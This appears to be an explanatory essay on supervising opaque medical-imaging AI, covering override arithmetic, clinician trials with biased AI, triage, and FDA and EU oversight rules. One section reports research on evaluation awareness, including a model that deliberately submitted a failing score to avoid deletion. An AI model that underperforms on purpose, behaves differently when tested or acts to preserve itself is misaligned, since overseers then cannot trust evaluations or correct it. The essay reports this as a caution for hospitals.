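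In other ways, a model is easier to test than a doctor. Researchers can run it on 10,000 altered images overnight and see which changes affect its answer. A doctor taking the same test would get tired, remember earlier cases and perhaps try to appear consistent. So people can investigate a model thoroughly, but mostly by experimenting on many images, whereas they can ask a doctor about the patient in front of her.

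A second opinion from another radiologist also gives a hospital some protection against mistakes that a second copy of the same model would not. If two radiologists each miss 20 per cent of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of cancers will get past both. A model that misses 20 per cent will miss the same cancers when it is run again on the same scans. Real radiologists share training and find many of the same cases difficult, so the true figure for a pair would be higher than 4 per cent, but the second opinion would still help. However, if researchers find a fault in a model, one update can correct it in every hospital.

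The comparison with doctors shows that requiring full transparency is unfair, since no person could meet that standard, but it doesn't justify exempting AI from questioning. Doctors earn trust partly through their results and partly by giving reasons that others can check. When a model detects a pattern nobody can identify, people can judge it only by its results.

### When a system may recognise the test

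A proven record is evidence of future performance only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. General-purpose AI models may behave differently, because some can recognise when they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

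A test result can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A model that can lower its score in a test might also behave better in a test than it does afterwards.

These findings come from safety research, not from tests on medical scans, and they don't show that such models read X-rays differently when they are being tested. But hospitals that use general-purpose models can't assume that a good test result will carry over to ordinary use. A silent run on real patients is better evidence than a published set of questions because it is much closer to ordinary use.

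The problem of a model recognising a test and changing its answers does not arise for a plain image classifier such as REDMOD or the retinal networks. Such a classifier has no information about what its score is for and no aim it could pursue by changing its answer. It may still do worse in a clinic because the scans there are different.

### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish, such as how much accuracy an interpretable model loses on a given task, whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes, and how often a validated model fails after a change of scanner. The answers are likely to differ between tasks, so neither London's examples from drug treatment nor Rudin's from criminal justice can settle the matter for CT scans.

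Whether the more accurate model is better for patients is also partly a factual question. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 out of 100 cancers, but doctors act on only two-thirds of its correct flags because they can't see what it found. They would diagnose 60 cancers. If an interpretable model detects 80 and doctors act on nine-tenths of its correct flags, they would diagnose 72. London's third premise therefore needs evidence about how doctors respond as well as how well the model performs. More trust isn't always better, though, because doctors may also act on more false alarms.

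Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose doctors diagnose 90 of 100 cancers with the opaque model and 85 with the interpretable one, with the same number of false alarms. Somebody who cares only about health would choose the opaque model. Somebody who thinks patients have a right to contest a medical judgement might accept five more missed cancers to protect that right, or might accept one but not five, and no trial could settle which number is acceptable.

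How much evidence a hospital should demand depends on how likely a mistake is, which researchers can estimate, and how bad it would be, which is a value judgment. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that people should require stronger validation and more transparency when a mistake would do more harm. A single standard for all medical AI is therefore hard to defend. A 2025 review of the debate by Blackman and Veerapen similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

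In his March 2026 essay *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt puts rigorous validation first and interpretable design second, and would use explanations added afterwards only to audit a whole model. If the interpretable model is less accurate than the opaque one, he would offer hospitals both, so that they, and perhaps patients, could choose according to their own values. But a hospital that ran both on the same scan would sometimes find that the opaque model flagged it and the interpretable one cleared it, and would still have to decide which to follow.

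## Can a human supervisor catch the errors of a system that sees more?

One way to settle such conflicts is to let a doctor overrule the software whenever she thinks it is wrong. This protects patients only if she can tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

### When overriding helps

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 out of 100 patients and a doctor for 80, and their mistakes are unrelated.

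| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 26 patients, and the AI is right about 18 of those, or 69 per cent. If the doctor overrides the AI every time, accuracy falls from the AI's 90 per cent to her own 80. If she tosses a coin each time, it falls to 85.

She can beat the AI only by overriding selectively. Let *h* be the share of the 8 correctable mistakes that she corrects, and *f* the share of the 18 correct answers that she wrongly overrides. Out of 100 patients,

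number right = 90 + 8*h* − 18*f*

Overriding therefore helps only if *h* is more than 2.25 times *f*. A doctor who corrects 6 of the 8 mistakes and wrongly overrides 3 of the 18 correct answers raises accuracy to 93 per cent. The most she could reach is 98 per cent, because she and the system are both wrong about the other two patients.

A more accurate AI is harder to improve on. If it were right 97 per cent of the time, *h* would have to be about 8 times *f*. Shared mistakes, which might arise because the AI learned from doctors' labels, also make her job harder. If she and the original AI were both wrong about 6 patients instead of 2, *h* would have to be 3.5 times *f*.

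Disagreement between the supervisor and the system still shows which patients need more attention, because when the two agree they are right 97 per cent of the time.

To settle a disagreement with the AI, the doctor needs information that helps her tell when it is likely to be wrong. This information doesn't have to come from the image, and she doesn't need to know what the AI detects. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients have an implant, and the AI is right about only 6 of those 10, while the doctor is right about 8. If she overrides the AI for those patients and follows it for everyone else, accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent.

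### Doctors given bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice when an AI is wrong. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

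Each participant judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw an image-based explanation with every prediction. Some explanations of the biased model highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

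| Advice | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0 per cent. Bad advice lowered accuracy far more than good advice raised it. On these figures, an AI that gave no explanations would lower accuracy overall if it were biased in more than about one case in five. For an AI that gave explanations, the threshold would be about one in three.

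That difference may be due to chance. The explanations reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points, but the results are compatible with anything from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that explanations did not mitigate the harm is slightly too strong, because a worthwhile benefit remains possible. But the participants clearly did not recover most of what they had lost, even though some of the explanations showed them the fault.

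Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An average accuracy score doesn't show which is happening. Among the 100 patients in the example, one doctor might correct 6 of the AI's 8 correctable mistakes but wrongly override 9 of the 18 correct answers, while another corrects no mistakes and wrongly overrides 3 correct answers. Both would be right about 87 patients, although the first doctor distrusts the AI too much and the second rarely overrides it but is wrong whenever she does.

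The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only 8 studies, about one in six of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the 8, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also had a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked under the three conditions one after another, so some of the improvement might have come from practice, and the averages do not show how often they followed the AI into a mistake.

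Another of the 8 studies randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without catching more errors.

Heatmaps did help in the lung-lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, but the radiologists in it could see the lesions for themselves. Similarly, the participants in Jabbour's study had X-rays and laboratory results that they knew how to interpret.

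A doctor supervising a model that detects something invisible to her has much less evidence for judging whether it is right. If her own reading is no better than guessing and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, it is also right in 90 per cent of their disagreements. Her overrides would improve accuracy only if she were more than 9 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, and nothing she could see in the image would help her do that.

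### Other ways to supervise

A hospital can avoid asking her to judge each case by eye.

Suppose the 26 patients in dispute all have another test that is right 95 per cent of the time and whose errors are unrelated to those of the AI and the doctor. Accuracy rises to about 97 per cent, which the doctor could match by overriding the AI only if her overrides were almost perfect. When the AI detects something she cannot see, everyone it flags can have the second test, as with the MRI scans in the Stockholm trial. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* lists guiding decisions about extra screening as one use of AI risk scores. But second tests cost money and can harm healthy people, and some diseases have no second test that works early enough.

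A model can abstain when it is uncertain. Developers can have it do so if its score is close to the cut-off, if several separately trained networks disagree, or if the image is unlike those in the training set. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients, made up of 76 of the 80 it is surest about and 14 of the other 20. If a doctor takes those 20 and is right about 16, the total rises to 92.

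That assumes she does as well on the AI's difficult cases as on ordinary ones. If she were right about only 65 per cent of them, the total would fall to 89, and the hospital would do better to accept the AI's answers on them. If no doctor can see the sign, the hospital would have to send the uncertain cases for another test or wait for a later scan.

Abstention also does little about shortcuts. A model that has learned to recognise a hospital's metal marker may assign high confidence to its answer whenever the marker appears. Its confidence measures how clearly the image contains the patterns it learned, and those may be the wrong ones.

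AI and people can divide the cases between them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The AI had an AUC of 0.93. If it had read every examination first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, people would have had about 70 per cent less reading to do, but 2.7 per cent of the cancers that the programme found at screening would have been missed.

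The study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on the AI. The 2.7 per cent counts only losses, though the AI may also have given high scores to some women whose cancers the radiologists missed. Old records cannot show whether a radiologist would have acted on those scores.

Under such a scheme, no supervisor looks at the low-risk scans, and checking a sample of them would reveal little. If one cleared scan in 5,000 contained a cancer that a radiologist could see, a random sample of 1,000 would have only an 18 per cent chance of including one. Having the AI instead reread scans that radiologists have passed as normal keeps people involved in every case but saves them no work. Yao and Chae also discuss a French study of AI doing this.

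**Monitoring across patients.** Even if a doctor cannot tell whether they or the AI are right about a particular patient, a hospital can find out which of them is usually right when they disagree. If it records every disagreement and later learns the truth about 100 of them, the AI in the example should be right in about 69. If the AI were no better than the doctor in disagreements, the chance of it being right that often would be less than 1 in 5,000. The hospital could also calculate *h* and *f* for its own staff to learn whether their overrides help.

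The record has to include the flags that doctors dismissed, and a wrong dismissal can look right for years if the patient isn't tested again. Giving a second test to a random share of patients whose flags were dismissed would reveal some of these mistakes sooner, though some of the people tested would be healthy.

### What the United States requires

American law treats image-analysis AI as a medical device. It exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if the software does not analyse medical images, as Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains. Doctors must also be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. An understandable basis can therefore help some software avoid regulation as a device, but not software that analyses medical images.

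Clairity Breast is an example of what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for instead. The software estimates a woman's risk of developing or being diagnosed with breast cancer within five years from her mammogram alone. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a company news release, describes it as using patterns that may not be visible to the human eye.

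In its order of 30 May 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised the product under the name Allix5 and set conditions for all software of this type. Makers have to:

- test it on representative patients whose images played no part in its development, and report results by site, imaging equipment and relevant groups of patients;
- show that its output is reproducible across equipment, settings and positions of the patient;
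- describe the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs, and show that the software checks whether an image is good enough to process;
- tell users about the test results and about patients for whom it may not work;
- monitor its performance after sale and report the current results to users.

The order does not require anyone to identify the features in the mammogram that raise a woman's score. A technical document can describe every layer of a network without identifying any of those features.

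Innolitics' *Allix5*, a copy of the FDA's published summary, describes the main study, which was retrospective and used 77,511 examinations of 44,112 women at five sites that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.70, compared with a goal of 0.64 that the FDA based on traditional risk models. It was 0.66 when the researchers excluded women diagnosed with cancer soon after a suspicious mammogram. The AUC was 0.72 on one model of mammography machine and 0.70 on the other, so the software's performance cannot come from telling the two apart.

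The summary also shows that the system overestimated risk for the women it scored highest, which a supervisor needs to know. Among women without a current cancer, the tenth with the highest scores had an average predicted risk of 8.65 per cent, but only 5.73 per cent developed cancer. The label therefore advises caution with scores above 5 per cent. The FDA reasons that the error should rarely change a woman's care, because guidelines recommend extra screening or prevention at a risk of 1.7 or 3 per cent. That is reasonable for screening, but a woman deciding whether to take a preventive drug may care whether her risk is 6 or 9 per cent.

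The study did not show that the software works for women with breast implants, because only 21 of their examinations preceded a cancer diagnosis. It also did not show acceptable agreement between predicted and actual risk for Asian women, women under 50 or women aged 65 and over. Some of those groups may have been too small to show it.

In a test that simulated repeated mammograms, a woman's score also typically varied by 17.5 per cent of its value. A score of 3 per cent could easily have been 2.5 or 3.5, which would put her on the other side of a guideline's threshold. A doctor who learns this from the manual can allow for this variation when a score is borderline, even without knowing what the software detects.

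The FDA does not expect a radiologist to check the score against the image. She should finish reading the mammogram before considering the score, and the label must warn that the score should not guide her reading. Doctors must also consider other clinical information, though they cannot tell how much of it the score already reflects.

The order lists over-reliance as a risk and prescribes labelling and monitoring as remedies. A warning may not be enough, since clinicians in Jabbour's experiment followed bad advice even when an explanation exposed the fault. The order requires tests of the software's performance but not of how well doctors perform when they use it.

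Clairity Breast is now in clinical use. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that a Boston hospital gave a patient the first score. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* in late November 2026 included AI software that predicts risk up to five years ahead from tomosynthesis.

The FDA has not finished its broader guidance. In January 2025 it published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their use, including transparency and bias. MedTech Dive reports that the agency plans a final version, and an FDA agenda lists it as still to be completed. For devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August and asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor them.

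### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements are met.

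The article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for malfunctions. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article also covers overriding an output and stopping the system. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *EU AI Act human oversight* notes.

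None of this clearly requires anyone to know which patterns a model uses. A doctor could know that a score of 5 per cent means about 5 cancers in 100 similar women, and that the developers never showed the software works for women with implants. She would then understand some of the software's capacities and limitations without knowing why it gave her patient that score. A court might read the duty to interpret outputs more strictly, but no such duty applies to medical devices yet.

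All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements, including Article 14, for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Systems already in use before August 2028 will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An opaque model sold to private clinics in early 2028 could therefore stay in use indefinitely without meeting Article 14, as long as its design didn't change significantly.

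The EU may also reduce the requirements for some devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision that allows the European Commission to limit duties under the Act, including human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers. The EU is also revising its medical device law, and that proposal was still under debate in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

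It is odd to require awareness of automation bias, because a doctor who is aware of it may still not know which outputs to reject. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

A more demanding test would measure what supervisors do. A hospital could give its doctors a practice set of 1,000 old scans, including 50 with outputs it knows are wrong, and count how many wrong and how many correct outputs they reject. If they rejected 20 of the 50 wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones, they would be four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. They would still increase the total number of errors, because they would remove 20 and introduce 95.
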